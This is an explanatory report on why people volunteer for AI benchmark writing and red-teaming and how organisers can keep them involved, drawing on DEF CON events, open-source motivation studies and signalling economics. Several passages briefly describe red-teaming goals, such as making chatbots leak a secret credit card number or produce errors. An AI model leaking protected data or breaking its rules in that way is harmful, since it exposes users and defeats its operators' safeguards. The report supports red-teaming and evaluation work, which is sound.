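# Sustaining volunteer participation in open AI evaluation and red-teaming

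## Who tests AI systems without a wage, and why too few people do

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. AI companies, governments and specialist firms employ people to run these tests. Much of the public evidence about AI also depends on volunteers, who work without a wage or guaranteed fee, though some may win a prize. Some volunteers write questions for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Others do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or break its rules so that someone can report and fix the failure. The organiser is the person or body that sets the rules and collects the results.

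What was then the largest public red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. Its organisers were AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, and SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, two groups that promote public involvement in AI. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible by making large language models, the programs behind chatbots, fail in specific ways. One challenge was to make a model get a sum wrong, and another was to extract a credit card number that the model was supposed to keep secret. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) follows a participant, Ben Bowman, as he extracts the number.

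The organisers' report puts attendance at 2,244. In its summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers thank the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for its sponsorship. According to their press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models tested came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI built the testing platform, and the National Science Foundation and the Congressional AI Caucus supported the event. NVIDIA, one of the firms whose models were tested, also donated the prizes, three graphics processors worth about $4,500 each.

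Attendance fell short of the 3,000 or more that the organisers had forecast in Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*, but lack of interest was not the reason. According to their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, about 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened on the first day, so at least some of them never got a turn. A free hour with a famous chatbot, in good company, attracts plenty of people, but most test work is less fun.

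### Five kinds of contribution

| Contribution | Time | Skill | What the contributor receives | Who can use the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting between two anonymous answers | A minute or two per vote | Enough knowledge to tell which answer is better | Free use of the models | Anyone can read the ranking; the platform holds the votes |
| Writing benchmark questions | Hours per question, plus review | Usually expert knowledge of a subject | Often co-authorship, sometimes a prize | Anyone, unless the organiser keeps the questions private |
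| Joining a red-teaming contest or public event | From under an hour to several weeks | From none to professional | Access, practice, company, a chance at a prize | The tested companies, and researchers if the organiser releases the data |
| Maintaining shared test code | Weeks or months | Software engineering and some statistics | Teaching, a public record of work, occasionally a grant | Anyone |
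| Probing models as a hobby | As much as the person likes | Curiosity and patience | Enjoyment, attention from other enthusiasts | Anyone who sees the post |

Voting takes the least effort from volunteers. On sites such as Arena, formerly LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. The visitor wanted an answer anyway, so voting adds almost no work. The site turns the votes into a ranking.

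Writing questions is much harder, especially at the level of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions. Safety questions are also difficult because experts disagree about the right answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One, who worked on mental health, said the experts needed training sessions, long group discussions and several rounds of labelling before they agreed well enough on what counted as harm. Even finding a time when everyone was free was "extremely hard", the developer said.

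Contests vary most. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people. Time limits generally ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from lay people to licensed professionals. Some organisers offered money, while others only appealed to people to contribute to AI safety. At the expensive end, Gray Swan (2025) reports a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes.

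Shared test code is the least visible of the five. A benchmark usually starts as a research paper with rough code, which somebody has to rewrite so that others can run it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers do this for Inspect Evals, a free library of such tests. One project manager leads five to ten engineers for five weeks. Each engineer writes a plan, gets it reviewed, writes the code and checks a partner's work. They then run leading models on part of the test, compare the scores with the published ones and investigate any gap of more than 5%. Such gaps are fairly common, because papers often leave out the exact settings.

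Individuals outside these groups can spend far more time on it. In *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a project page on a grants site, Duong reports planning two months of work on Inspect, the software the library runs on, and spending seven. That work led to 56 accepted code changes. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which created Inspect, counts more than 240 contributors since its public release. The DEF CON event drew nine times as many people in two and a half days.

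Hobbyists can test AI systems without an organiser. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary users have posted surprising and harmful outputs on social media since the launch of ChatGPT. It also notes that public red-teaming events let outsiders examine only systems that a company has already built, and give them no say while the company is building them.

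### Why people leave the work to others

Published test results are a public good because anyone can use them without paying, and one person's use does not use them up. A ranking of models helps someone who has never voted as much as it helps someone who has voted a hundred times. Each person therefore gains by leaving the work to others, which economists call free-riding. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, who run a shared database of test results, apply this argument to their own field in *Every Eval Ever* (2026). They write that everyone needs evaluation infrastructure, yet "no single entity has sufficient incentive to build it alone".

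Firms face the same choice. AISI reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own testing software, because Inspect already had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. The decision was sensible and probably made Apollo's tests easier for others to reuse, but somebody else had to spend the time building those features.

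Benchmark questions are a slightly unusual public good because they become less useful over time. Li and colleagues explain that developers may train new models on publicly available questions, after which a high score proves little. Open-source software can go on working for years after its author loses interest, but a benchmark needs new questions, so its organiser has to go back to the volunteers for them.

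Having more potential contributors does not necessarily make it more likely that one of them will do the work, because free-riding also increases. The economist Justin Johnson showed this in a 1999 model of open-source software, which *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2000) summarises. In the model, a single program would be a public good for everyone able to write it. Each potential developer knows how burdensome the work would be for them and how much they would value using the program, but does not know either of these things about the others.

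The volunteer's dilemma, a simpler textbook game, shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *n* people each value a finished test at 10, and that any one of them could write it with effort equivalent to 4. They all decide at the same moment, without talking, and each stays out with probability *q*. A person who writes the test always gets 10 − 4 = 6. A person who stays out gets 10 if someone else writes it and 0 otherwise, for an average of 10 × (1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). In equilibrium the two options are equally good, so *q*^(*n*−1) = 0.4.

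- With 2 people, each stays out 40% of the time, and the test gets written with probability 84%.
- With 10 people, each stays out about 90% of the time, and the probability falls to 64%.
- With 100 people, it is about 60%.

Real groups can avoid this problem by talking, or an organiser can post a list of wanted tests and let people claim them, as Abbas and colleagues do. A bigger crowd is also more likely to include someone who finds the job unusually easy or badly needs the result. This is why Johnson finds only that adding people does not necessarily help. Still, advertising more widely may not fix a shortage on its own.

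### When a person contributes

Lerner and Tirole also state the condition under which a programmer joins a project, and it fits test work equally well. A person contributes if

**current benefit − current cost + delayed payoff > 0.**

Current benefit is any payment plus whatever use the contributor has for the work. Current cost is mostly time that could have gone to something else. The delayed payoff is later job offers and the respect of peers, both of which depend on signalling, or showing others an ability they cannot observe directly. Lerner and Tirole treat enjoyment as lowering the cost of time. The example below counts it as a current benefit instead, which leaves the sum unchanged.

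Free-riding affects the first term. If somebody else would write the test anyway, a person can use it without helping, so its usefulness gives them no reason to help.

In an example with invented figures, a student and a senior engineer could each spend 20 hours adding a test to a shared library.

| | Student | Senior engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Current benefit (enjoyment, learning) | $150 | $200 |
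| Current cost (20 hours, at $15 and $150) | $300 | $3,000 |
| Delayed payoff (reputation, job prospects) | $500 | $100 |
| **Sum** | **+$350** | **−$2,700** |

The student contributes and the engineer does not, although the engineer enjoys the work more and would probably do it better. A one-in-ten chance at a $500 prize adds $50 to each column and changes neither decision. If the student's name were removed from the work, the student would lose the delayed payoff and stop contributing, because the sum would be −$150. The engineer might join if her own team needed the test and would otherwise spend $4,000 building it, which would raise her sum to +$1,300. Lerner and Tirole found that all three open-source projects they studied began with this sort of need, as their founders tried to fix problems in their daily work. People who write exam questions for a chatbot seldom have such a need, so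 lessons from open source probably apply better to test code than to question-writing.

Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is enjoyable, interesting or felt to be right. Extrinsic motivation means doing it for a separate result, such as money, a job or status. The prizes at DEF CON in 2023 were worth about $6 per participant, so money cannot have mattered much to most people. The winner, Stanford student Cody Ho, said in the Business Wire release that learning how such attacks work was important, but also that "it is just really fun for me". Companies that consult outside experts often rely on extrinsic rewards other than cash. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) lists clout, job opportunities, bragging rights and credits for using the company's models.

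Lerner and Tirole doubt that fun explains volunteering, because a programmer on a commercial team could enjoy the same puzzles and companionship and also get paid. The objection is somewhat persuasive, but less so for an event like DEF CON. Most participants there had no such job available, and according to the report that OODA Loop reprints, some of the models were research versions with little safety training.

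The feeling of doing something useful is easier to lose, since it depends on hearing that somebody used the work. One developer who had published a benchmark and presented it at a conference told Li and colleagues that "we didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". Five interviews with people in universities and companies are too few to establish how common this is, but there is little reason to think unpaid contributors hear more.

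### What "sustained" means

Participation is sustained when enough people with the right skills produce usable work over repeated rounds, and headcounts measure only part of this. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that AI Village's event at DEF CON in 2024 had 495 participants, who prepared 200 reports of flaws in a single model and shared $7,400 in rewards. Attendance was less than a quarter of the 2023 figure, but the task had changed from timed challenges to written reports, so the drop is weak evidence that people had lost interest. The two totals also don't show how many people attended both years. Singapore has also repeated its public challenge. The first, in late 2024, drew over 350 participants from nine countries, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), and IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) describes a later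 one.

Not everything volunteers submit is usable. In 2023, DEF CON participants submitted 6,384 conversations in which they believed they had met a challenge. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge* slides list 2,702 as accepted, and someone had to sort through the rest.

This kind of work came to limit Inspect Evals. The library had grown from over 70 tests to over 90 by September 2025, when its maintainers were appealing for money in Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* (2025). On 8 May 2026 it stopped accepting code for new tests because keeping so many working to a good standard in one package "was not sustainable", according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Contributors can still list a test there, but they must host and maintain the code themselves. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* says the project now accepts submissions to the library's own code only from people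 it has approved in advance; anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the test logs.

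## Finding out what contributors want

Organisers who guess what contributors want can easily be wrong. The organisers of an event where AI systems competed against people at hacking expected start-ups in the field to join for the publicity a good result would bring. They invited nine, and none accepted. Three individuals and one start-up got in touch without an invitation. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), the organisers suggest that the nine already had customers or other ways of proving themselves, and so did not need a public ranking. Asking two or three of them beforehand would have taken little effort.

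For over twenty years, researchers have asked open-source programmers why they contribute, so an organiser can start from the programmers' answers. The closest equivalent for AI red-teaming is a study consisting of 28 interviews.

### What open-source contributors say

Anyone may read, use and change the code of open-source software. In *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, Lakhani and Wolf (2005) surveyed 684 people who worked on 287 open-source projects on the website SourceForge. They emailed developers in late 2001 and spring 2002, and about a third replied. Each respondent picked up to three reasons for working on one project.

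| Reason | Everyone | Volunteers | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 44.9% | 46.1% | 43.1% |
| To improve programming skills | 41.3% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Needs the software for work | 33.8% | 19.3% | 55.7% |
| Believes that code should be open | 33.1% | 34.8% | 30.6% |
| Needs the software outside work | 29.7% | 37.0% | 18.9% |
| Feels an obligation, as a user of open-source software | 28.6% | 29.6% | 26.9% |
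| Likes working with the team | 20.3% | 21.5% | 18.5% |
| Professional status | 17.5% | 13.9% | 22.8% |
| Reputation among open-source developers | 11.0% | 12.0% | 9.5% |

The paid group, about 40% of the sample, is broad enough to include people whose supervisors simply knew that they worked on the project during office hours.

Nearly 59% of respondents needed the software themselves, for work or other purposes, making this the most common reason for contributing overall. Among volunteers, stimulation and improving skills were each more common reasons than work needs or non-work needs taken separately. Lakhani and Wolf also found that how creative people felt on the project was the strongest predictor of the hours they put in. But all the predictors together accounted for only 18% of the variation in hours, and working long hours may itself make people feel more creative.

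Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, asked 242 contributors many of the same questions in the summer of 2020, recruiting them mostly through social media and their own contacts. This time people rated 21 statements and could agree with any number of them. Of those who answered, 93% agreed that they contributed to improve their skills. For other motives the researchers averaged agreement over two or three statements, and found 91% for fun, 85% for altruism (helping others and sharing knowledge) and 80% for kinship (liking the team and wanting to belong to the open-source world). The figure was 67% for career prospects and 28% for payment.

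Agreeing with a statement takes no effort, so these percentages come out high. Before showing the list, Gerosa and colleagues asked people to say in their own words why they started contributing and why they continued. Only 21% gave learning as a reason for starting. That figure is probably too low, since people leave out what they take for granted, but an organiser who plans around the 93% will overrate learning.

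| Reason given in the person's own words | For starting | For continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Own use of the software | 29.0% | 21.7% |
| Learning | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Altruism | 18.0% | 26.7% |
| Belief in open source | 12.9% | 8.8% |
| Pay | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Fun | 9.2% | 18.9% |
| Reputation | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| Career | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| Kinship | 3.2% | 8.8% |

Newcomers' and experienced contributors' motives changed in different ways. Among the 63 people with three years' experience or less, 4 started contributing to help their careers and 12 continued for that reason. Among the 65 with fifteen years or more, 10 started out of altruism and 22 continued for that reason, while the number motivated by pay rose from 5 to 16. The groups are small, but the pattern is plausible. Gerosa and colleagues advise projects to help newcomers build a portfolio and to show experienced contributors who uses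 their work.

### What AI red-teamers say

In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT and months before the first large DEF CON challenge. They contacted the most active people in online discussions of the subject, then asked each of them for more names. The group included Google and Microsoft staff, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Recruiting this way finds enthusiasts who post about what they do, but misses people who tried it once and got bored.

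Inie and colleagues mostly avoid counting motives, because they think nobody can meaningfully measure how many people felt something, or how strongly. They instead use rough terms, where "most" means more than half of the 28 people, "many" means 7 to 13, and "some" means 4 to 6. Their findings therefore cannot go in the same table as the open-source percentages, but readers can still compare the kinds of motive.

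The two groups are most alike in how much they enjoy the work. Most of the red-teamers did it simply for fun, in their own time. One of them answered, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another would start idly and get "trapped for an hour or two". Similarly, 73% of the programmers in Lakhani and Wolf's survey frequently or always lost track of time. However, much of the red-teamers' fun came from surprise, and chatbots like ChatGPT were then new to nearly everyone. The interviews cannot show how much of that fun would remain in a fifth round of testing with a fifth model. *WeAudit* (2025), which describes a tool that lets ordinary users check AI systems for harm, warns against relying on intrinsic motivation alone.

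While programmers talked about improving a skill, the red-teamers talked more about wanting to know what a model would do, or how the technology would affect their own lives. Beginners' motives may be closer to those of the programmers. Amari, a community college student whom Singh and colleagues interviewed after the 2023 DEF CON event, was glad to learn from "all these extremely intelligent people". Another participant told the interviewers that many of her peers planned to go back to college and start projects on generative AI.

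Red-teamers' altruism also differs from that of open-source contributors, who mostly want to help other developers and users. Many red-teamers worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems openly. One wanted to show that the head of OpenAI did not have the technology under control. Someone with that aim would suit a public event better than a test whose results the company keeps private. The red-teamers also disagreed about which failures matter. Several doubted that offensive language, which gets much of the press attention, does the most harm, and the dangers they raised most often included misinformation and automated hacking. A volunteer who worries about hacking may not return if the next session only tests for offensive language.

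Social contact seems to matter to both groups. One red-teamer described the scene as perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who swapped ideas in group chats and built on them as in improvised comedy. Interviewees were careful not to take credit for other people's ideas, and only one recalled any negative feedback. In the open-source survey, few people started contributing for the social contact, but nearly three times as many continued for it. A shared chat channel may therefore help more with keeping volunteers than with recruiting them.

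Many of the red-teamers also felt they should keep better records of their attempts. One described his system as "a jumbled mess". An organiser could offer a searchable log, a benefit that takes little effort to provide and is missing from the usual lists of motives.

Some of the 28 already did red-teaming or related research for a living, and another said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Many mentioned attention on social media when the interviewers asked directly about other outside rewards, and few of the open-source contributors brought up reputation unprompted. People may be reluctant to admit such motives, so their behavior is better evidence than their own accounts.

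Contributors can also have doubts about an event they are taking part in. Zuri, another student at DEF CON, liked the idea of a wider public shaping AI but worried that the companies were "just harvesting data". A list of reasons for joining doesn't cover such doubts, so the organiser has to ask about them separately.

### Which testers need the result

The groups differ most clearly in whether people contribute for their own use. A programmer who fixes a fault in the backup software she uses gets working backups, while a volunteer who gets a chatbot to reveal a secret number gets nothing to use afterward. Inie and colleagues do not describe own use as a main motive, although a few interviewees had motives close to it. Some explored models to make art, and one kept a spreadsheet to compare the strengths of different models.

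Programmers with little need for the software they write are probably the best guide to what volunteer testers want. Lakhani and Wolf grouped respondents by their pattern of answers, and 29% fell into a group motivated mainly by improving their skills (cited by 72% of the group) and by stimulation (69%). Only 12% of this group needed the code for work, and none needed it for anything else. They did not seem to care much about the finished product, so a project had to offer them interesting work.

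Some testers do need the result. Engineers about to build a product on a model, for example, need to know how it fails. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners said they took up the subject partly to fill technical gaps, and partly because of their organisations or regulatory demands. Such people usually test models as part of their jobs, but an employer might lend them to a shared test that covers something the firm needs.

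People also have a stake in the result when a failure would hurt them. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, where many people look down on such universities. The participants searched for the same prejudice in language models. The advertisement warned of offensive content, but 117 people still came forward. Each of the 20 received $38 for a session of two hours or more, so they were not volunteers, and the money probably attracted some of them. Afterwards, they felt more able to protect people like themselves, but they also felt some stress. Similarly, Amari thought that AI systems make more mistakes about Black people, and wanted more of the Black community to hear about the DEF CON event.

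Testers like these get what they need only if somebody fixes the faults they find. Before inviting them, an organiser should find out whether the company whose system is being tested will act on their reports.

People who join because they need something may also not stay. In the survey by Gerosa and colleagues, need was the most common reason for starting, but it fell more than any other reason when contributors were asked why they continued. A team that has got the test it wanted has little reason to return, so the organiser should count on that team for only one round.

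One question separates need from the other motives fairly well: "If somebody else ran this test and published the result, would you still want to take part?" Someone who only needs the result will probably say no and use the published result, while someone who comes for fun, practice or company will usually say yes.

### Why people's answers mislead

People overrate themselves in surveys. Amit and Feitelson (2024), in *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development*, compared developers' answers with their records on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Only 5.6% of respondents rated the quality of their own code below neutral. Yet those who said they wrote high-quality code spent a larger share of their work fixing bugs than 81% of GitHub developers. Those who called themselves productive made 3.14 code changes per working day, compared with 3.34 for everyone else.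 These answers concern skill, but people who exaggerate their skill may well exaggerate their generosity too.

Flattering answers can also be hard to reconcile. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties (standing offers to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report), surveyed over 2,000 hackers for a 2026 report. Financial gain was a motive for 74% of them, yet 85% said that reporting a critical flaw was more important than making money. The same person could truthfully give both answers, but neither shows what hackers would do if the money stopped, so an organiser deciding whether to offer prizes learns little from them.

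Answers also change over time. Amit and Feitelson put the same questions to 124 of their respondents again about a year later. The correlation between a person's two answers, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.68 for learning and only 0.43 for own use, the lowest of all the motives they compared. Some of the change probably reflected real changes in people's needs, but an organiser should still not rely on a year-old answer about own use.

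The hardest problem is that surveys usually reach only the people who stayed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organiser surveys 40 regular volunteers and finds that 30 joined for fun and 10 for their careers. That could have come about in two ways:

- 50 people joined for fun and 50 for their careers, and 30 of the fun-seekers stayed but only 10 of the others.
- 75 people joined for fun and 25 for their careers, and 40% of each group stayed.

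The organiser should recruit more fun-seekers only if they stay longer than the other group. The survey can't show whether they do, because its results would be the same either way. Only a record of people's reasons for joining, made when they joined, can show this. Gerosa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own survey, which asked current contributors to remember why they had started. People who had quit may have had different reasons.

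### What to add to a survey

The organiser can reach some of the people whom a survey of regulars misses by sending two or three exit questions to anyone who skips a round. One question should ask how others treated them, and the reply should be private, because Amit and Feitelson found that hostility was rare but lowered motivation, and that other people on the same project tended not to notice it. The organiser also has to ask people who signed up but sent nothing, since some potential contributors never submit what they find. In Bugcrowd's survey, 65% of hackers had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no clear, safe way to report it.

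Organisers can check what volunteers say against records of what they do. If volunteers say they came to learn but never open the reviewers' comments, either the comments are poor or learning was not the main attraction. Organisers can also look at which tasks people pick when they have a free choice, and what happened just before they stopped contributing. To link answers to behaviour, organisers can give each person a code number in place of a name, and should tell volunteers that they are doing this.

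A trial is the best way to find out whether a reward works. To test feedback, for example, an organiser could thank every contributor after a round and also tell a randomly chosen half what became of their submissions. The organiser then compares the two halves' return rates, meaning the share of each half that takes part in the next round. The two halves must otherwise be treated the same. The other half can hear about their submissions once the next round has started, so that nobody loses much.

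Small projects will struggle to run such a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the return rate from 20% to 30% at the usual significance level, an organiser needs about 290 people in each half. That is about 580 in total, more than the 495 who took part at DEF CON in 2024. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 80 in each half. A project with thirty volunteers is too small for either trial and will learn more by phoning the volunteers who left.

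### A short questionnaire

Only 521 of the 1,724 people who started Amit and Feitelson's 66-question survey finished it. Many stopped at questions about a code project they did not have. Six questions are probably enough for a volunteer project, and the answer to each should be able to change what the organiser does. The first is adapted from the interview guide in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a study of people who audit AI systems.

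| When | Question | What the organiser would change |
|---|---|---|
| On joining | How did you get involved, and what do you hope to achieve? (Own words, before any list) | Write the next invitation around the commonest answers, and advertise where people say they heard of the project. |
| On joining | Which one of these would you miss most: learning, fun, company, public credit, job prospects, a prize, or doing something useful? | For learning, assign a reviewer. For fun, offer a choice of tasks. For company, set up a chat channel or work in pairs. For credit or jobs, publish names with the work. For a prize, run a trial before spending much. For usefulness, report what happened to each submission. |
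| On joining | If somebody else ran this test and published the result, would you still want to take part? | If not, ask which result the person needs, let them work on that test, and do not count on them for the next round. |
| On joining | Which failure of AI systems worries you most? | Offer tasks on that failure, and say beforehand whether the tested company has agreed to fix what people find. |
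| After each round | What did you expect to happen to your work, and what did happen? | Correct the invitation if it promised too much, or send results sooner. |
| After a missed round | Why did you stop: no time, dull work, no reply, bad treatment, distrust of the company, or had you got what you came for? | Shorten the tasks, vary them, answer faster, deal with the person responsible, or explain who holds the data. If people got what they came for, leave them in peace. |

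The second question allows only one choice because people will otherwise agree with nearly everything, as they did with Gerosa and colleagues' 21 statements. The organiser should compare the answers of people who return with those of people who do not. If people who came to learn leave at twice the rate of everyone else, the teaching probably needs work. If most leavers say they got what they came for, the organiser should spend less effort winning them back and more finding new people like them.

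## Giving credit that others can see

Few open-source contributors bring up reputation or careers unprompted, but their behaviour suggests that many care about both. Programmers write more public code in the months before they change jobs, and do less of the work that earns public credit afterwards. An organiser who cannot pay volunteers can still credit them, but a name on a web page does little for a volunteer if no employer or fellow tester sees it.

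### How a signal works

Lerner and Tirole treat the two parts of the delayed payoff, job prospects and the respect of peers, as a single incentive to signal. The audiences can differ, since someone who mainly wants respect may turn down money and care more about impressing other testers than employers. But Lerner and Tirole expect the incentive to be stronger in both cases when

- the people who matter to the contributor can see the performance
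- effort makes more difference to the performance
- the performance reveals more about talent.

Spiegel (2005) built these conditions into a formal model in *The Incentive To Participate In Open Source Projects*. In the model, employers cannot tell who is talented or who tries hard. They see some of the successes, work out how likely each person is to be talented, and set pay accordingly.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. One tester in ten is talented. A talented tester who works hard has a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw, and everyone else, including talented testers who don't work hard, has a 5% chance. Employers hear about 60% of the flaws found. They would pay an extra $10,000 to someone they knew to be talented, and an extra $5,000 to someone with a 50% chance of being talented.

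Suppose employers expect talented testers to work hard. Among 1,000 testers, 50 talented people and 45 others find a flaw, so a person known to have found one is talented with probability 50/95, or 53%. For a person with no known flaw, the probability is 7%. The value of working hard is then

**chance that employers hear of a success × extra chance of success × rise in employers' confidence × extra pay**

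or 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.45 × $10,000, which comes to about $1,220. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance that a known finder is talented | Value of working hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | $1,220 |
| Employers hear about 30% of flaws, not 60% | 53% | $590 |
| Hard work by a talented tester gives a 25% chance of success, not 50% | 36% | $320 |
| Everyone else has a 25% chance of success, not 5% | 18% | $150 |
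| Employers expect nobody to work hard | 10% | $0 |

If the work takes 20 hours and the tester's time is worth $15 an hour, it costs $300, so it is worth doing only in the first three rows. Making the challenge easy enough for anyone to pass by luck does more damage here than halving the publicity.

The last row has the same people and task as the first, but employers have different expectations. If employers assume that no serious tester enters a contest, they attribute any success to luck. Serious testers then have no reason to enter, which makes the employers' assumption correct. Spiegel proves that this outcome is always possible in his model. He also finds that Lerner and Tirole's conditions increase effort only where the level of effort is stable, meaning that it would recover from a small disturbance. More publicity cannot help a contest in the last row, because employers learn nothing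 from a success there.

Lerner and Tirole make a similar point about which projects people choose. Programmers want an audience, which is mostly other programmers, so they join projects they expect others to join. The same project may therefore attract many contributors or none, depending on what everyone expects. Lerner and Tirole compare this with fashions in academic research, where one field can be neglected for years while another, no more interesting, attracts many researchers. They see some good in such fashions, since people work more carefully when they know that many others will examine the result.

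An organiser should therefore find an audience for the work before looking for volunteers. The organiser could get two or three employers or respected researchers to agree to read the best submissions, and name these readers in the invitation. It also helps to launch with enough finished work to show that the project is feasible, while leaving the hard problems open. When Linus Torvalds first sought help with the Linux operating system, he stressed how much creative programming it still needed. The organiser of a benchmark might publish fifty working questions, the scores of current models and a list of topics that nobody has covered.

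### What people do when a job is at stake

The best evidence for career motives comes from people who change jobs. In *Career Concerns As Public Good*, Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024) studied 22,896 GitHub users who moved to another city. About a third changed employer at the same time. The others also dealt with the disruption of a move, but apparently without a job search, so they are a reasonable comparison group. In the 15 months before the move, the job changers' coding activity rose by about 12% relative to the other movers'. An earlier version of the paper put the figure at 16%. The gap was widest 10 to 14 months before the move, when people would have been preparing applications. After the move, the job changers were about 8% less active than the comparison group, allowing for earlier differences.

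The rise was about twice as large in the best-paid programming languages as in lower-paid ones, and most of the extra work went into projects that no other user had bookmarked or copied. People who joined Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple or Microsoft showed no clear rise. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck suggest that these people already had strong credentials and did not need another signal.

The dates in this study are rough, because the data recorded each person's city and employer only about every six months. Someone learning a skill for the next job would also behave much like someone showing it off. For an organiser, though, the biggest weakness is that the main figures cover only single-contributor projects. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck chose these because employers struggle to judge one person's share of a team's work. The study is therefore good evidence that job seekers build personal portfolios,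 but weaker evidence that they would help with a shared test library. Such a library will appeal to them more if each test carries its author's name.

On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, answers earn reputation points when other users vote for them, but edits to other people's posts earn none. Xu, Nian and Cabral (2020), in *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, found that after starting a new job people cut their reputation-earning activity by 23.7% and their other activity by 7.4%. A new job leaves less time for both, so the difference of about 16 percentage points is a rough estimate of the career motive's effect.

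The estimate assumes that a busy person would otherwise cut both activities equally. But an answer may take an uninterrupted hour and an edit two minutes, so people might give up answers first whatever their motives. Xu and colleagues report evidence against several other explanations, including a mismatch between the new job and the person's old skills. Their sample was also unusual because, according to their 2014 draft, it came from an invitation-only jobs board where employers paid to see candidates' profiles and records of answers. Most AI testers don't have such an attentive audience.

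Neither of these studies shows whether the signal raises pay. Research on Apache, the free software that runs many websites, comes closer. Apache has five ranks, and existing members promote people when they judge that their work deserves it. The second rank, committer, brings the right to change the code directly. *Economic Incentives for Participating in Open Source Software Projects* (Hann, Roberts and colleagues, 2002) compared the pay of 137 contributors in the United States. Those who had reached committer or higher by 1999 earned about 29% more in 2000 than other contributors with similar education, experience and employers. The number of contributions a person made had no significant effect on pay.

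Later work with more years of data gives lower figures. Spiegel cites a 2004 version that found gains of 13% to 27%, depending on rank, and *All Are Not Equal* (Hann, Roberts and Slaughter, 2013) puts the gain at up to 18%. Even this may overstate what the rank itself is worth, because someone who finishes difficult work and persuades colleagues may win both a promotion at Apache and a pay rise from an employer who has never heard of Apache's ranks. The first study was also small. Of its 137 contributors, 93 had only started in 2000 or later, so the comparison rests on the ranks of the other 44.

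Still, the distinction between rank and quantity is useful, because an employer can understand the rank of "committer" much faster than they can read a hundred code changes. Organisers of AI tests usually publish counts, such as questions accepted or flaws found. They could also let experienced contributors promote others after reviewing their work, and publish the reasons for each promotion.

Recognition seems to motivate people even without the prospect of a job. Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, ran an experiment with 12,182 Stack Overflow users, most of them far less active than those Xu and colleagues studied. Jiang randomly chose some users and gave each one anonymous vote for a recent answer. This made them about 15% more likely to answer again, and the difference lasted at least four months. The effect was largest among people with little or moderate experience,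 and the quality of their answers did not fall. Stack Overflow's own jobs board was closed while Jiang was giving out the votes, so career motives are a less likely explanation.

However, a vote both raises a person's public score and shows them that somebody found their answer useful, so the experiment cannot separate the wish for status from the wish to help. An organiser doesn't need to separate them. It takes a reviewer less than a minute to publicly thank a newcomer for a good first submission, and this kind of thanks probably affects newcomers most.

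### Four kinds of credit in AI testing

Organisers of AI tests mostly offer a place on a leaderboard, credit by name for a finding, co-authorship or a certificate. The scores in the table show how well each meets Lerner and Tirole's three conditions. They are judgements, since nobody has measured how much AI testers value these forms of credit.

| Credit | Do the right people see it? | Does effort affect it? | Does it reveal talent? |
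|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard rank | High among testers and the contest's sponsors, low elsewhere | High | Medium: it mixes skill with the number of attempts |
| Named finding | Medium: high if published with the results, none if the tester must keep it secret | Medium: luck plays a part | High: a reader can follow the reasoning |
| Co-authorship, many authors | High in universities, medium elsewhere | Low once the person has qualified | Low |
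| Co-authorship, with each person's part stated | High in universities, medium elsewhere | High | High |
| Certificate of attendance | Medium: it goes on a CV | Low | Low |
| Certificate with a practical exam | Medium: it goes on a CV | High | Medium: it depends on how many people fail |

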